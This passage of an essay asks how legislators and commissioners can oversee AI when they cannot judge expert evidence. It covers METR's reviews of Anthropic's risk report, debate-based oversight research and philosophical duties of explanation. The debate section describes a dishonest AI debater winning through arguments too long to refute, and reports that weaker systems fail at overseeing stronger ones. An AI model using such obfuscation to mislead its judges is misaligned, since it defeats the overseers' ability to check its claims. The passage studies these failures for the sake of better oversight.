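A legislator can learn something useful from this disagreement without knowing how the models work or how they were trained. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers it under the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". She may think the matter is closed if she remembers only the second half, but if she asks why METR thinks the risk is low, she learns that the answer depends on what the models can't yet do. A verdict on July's models therefore tells her little about next year's, and she might write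 a law that requires a new assessment whenever a company builds a substantially more capable model.

METR soon gained much better access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that Anthropic kept no veto over the staff's published risk analysis. Anthropic could still remove confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster.

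The reviewers therefore knew more than before, and readers had to take more on trust. The evidence also left room for disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A legislator can understand why that dispute matters but can't assess the evidence needed to settle it.

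### Letting AI systems argue in front of a layperson

A commissioner who can't judge either expert's evidence might do better if each expert has to expose the other's mistakes. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a less knowledgeable person judges. They hoped that defending a lie would be harder than refuting one.

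Researchers usually test this by giving the debaters information that the judge lacks. The debaters read a long story and argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge hasn't read the story but can see the passages they quote, and software confirms that the quotations are real. In the comparison condition, *consultancy*, the judge hears from only one adviser, who argues for the wrong answer half the time.

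Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that reading a short argument for each answer did not help people choose the right one. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues let human debaters reply to each other over several rounds. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after a consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer.

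Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. Weaker language models improved from 48 to 76 per cent as judges. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, which is encouraging given how persuasive AI systems can be. When both sides are persuasive, the one defending the truth seems to have an advantage.

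Debate's advantage depends on the task. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker language models as judges on a wider range of questions, including mathematics and logic. Debate consistently beat consultancy when the adviser was assigned a side at random. But when the debaters could not quote from a text hidden from the judge, debate was not reliably better than letting the judge answer alone. In a 2025 study by Salman Rahman and colleagues, people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 about 10 per cent more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy. People who began with mainstream views gained more than sceptics did.

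A large gap in ability is a further problem. Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) used Elo ratings, as in chess, to estimate how often a weaker AI system could successfully oversee a stronger one. At a gap of 400 points, where the stronger player is expected to score about ten times as much as the weaker, oversight by debate succeeded 52 per cent of the time. That is too low for an overseer to rely on, though oversight succeeded at most 14 per cent of the time in the other three games they tried.

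Beth Barnes, who later founded METR and co-wrote its October review, described another difficulty in 2020. A dishonest debater can build an argument with so many steps that an honest opponent knows it must contain an error but can't find it. The judge then hears a detailed argument from one side, while the other can only say that something is wrong with it.

In the experiments with stories, judges were also protected by the fact that a debater who lied risked having the other quote the passage that disproved it. Overseers often lack this protection. When METR and Anthropic disagreed about automated research, most of the passages METR would have wanted to quote were confidential. A commissioner with legal powers could reproduce the experimental conditions better than a newspaper reader could, by ordering both sides to argue in private with the documents in front of her.

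### Reasons that the public can assess

Even if a commissioner always chose the right expert, some philosophers would say that she and the company still owed people an explanation. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), Kate Vredenburgh bases this duty on people's interest in *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to look after their own interests within institutions that have power over them. The woman who wants a loan needs to know the bank's rules beforehand so that she can plan, and afterwards so that she can object if the bank misapplied them. A certificate that the bank's system is 95 per cent accurate doesn't help her do either, and she might be among the 5 per cent it gets wrong.

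Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024) that the powerful must be able to explain their decisions to the whole community as well as to the people directly affected. He holds that power is legitimate only if reasonably competent members of the community can determine that the right people are using it in the right way. If a government lets an AI system decide who receives benefits and can say only that experts found it reliable, citizens can't tell whether the system follows the policy they voted for. Good results would not be enough, just as a judge who reached the right verdicts but never gave reasons would still be doing the job badly.

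One can reply that institutions already meet such duties through intermediaries. Few citizens can interpret a clinical trial, so in Europe the medicines agency's experts assess the data, and the agency publishes a technical report and a summary for the public. Citizens learn what a drug is for, how well it worked in trials and why the agency thought the benefits outweighed the risks. They can discuss these reasons, and scientists outside the agency can challenge the details. Under a similar arrangement for AI, a developer would explain its system to specialists, the specialists would tell the commissioner what the verdict depends on, and she would give the public her reasons for acting on it.

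This meets much of Lazar's demand, because citizens need to assess how officials use their power, and that rarely requires a description of a neural network. But the intermediaries must have access to the evidence, must not depend on the company's goodwill, and must be free to say what they found. METR's work in 2026 only partly met these conditions. Its October review relied on Anthropic's own report. METR had much better access for its November assessment, but the assessment omitted most of the decisive evidence. A public agency with power to demand documents could have better access and more independence, but it too might have to keep trade secrets, and citizens would then have to trust its summary.

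Intermediaries do less to address Vredenburgh's concern. An inspector could tell the woman that the bank's system is accurate and lawful, and even that it treated her correctly, but she would still need to know which debt to pay off before applying again.
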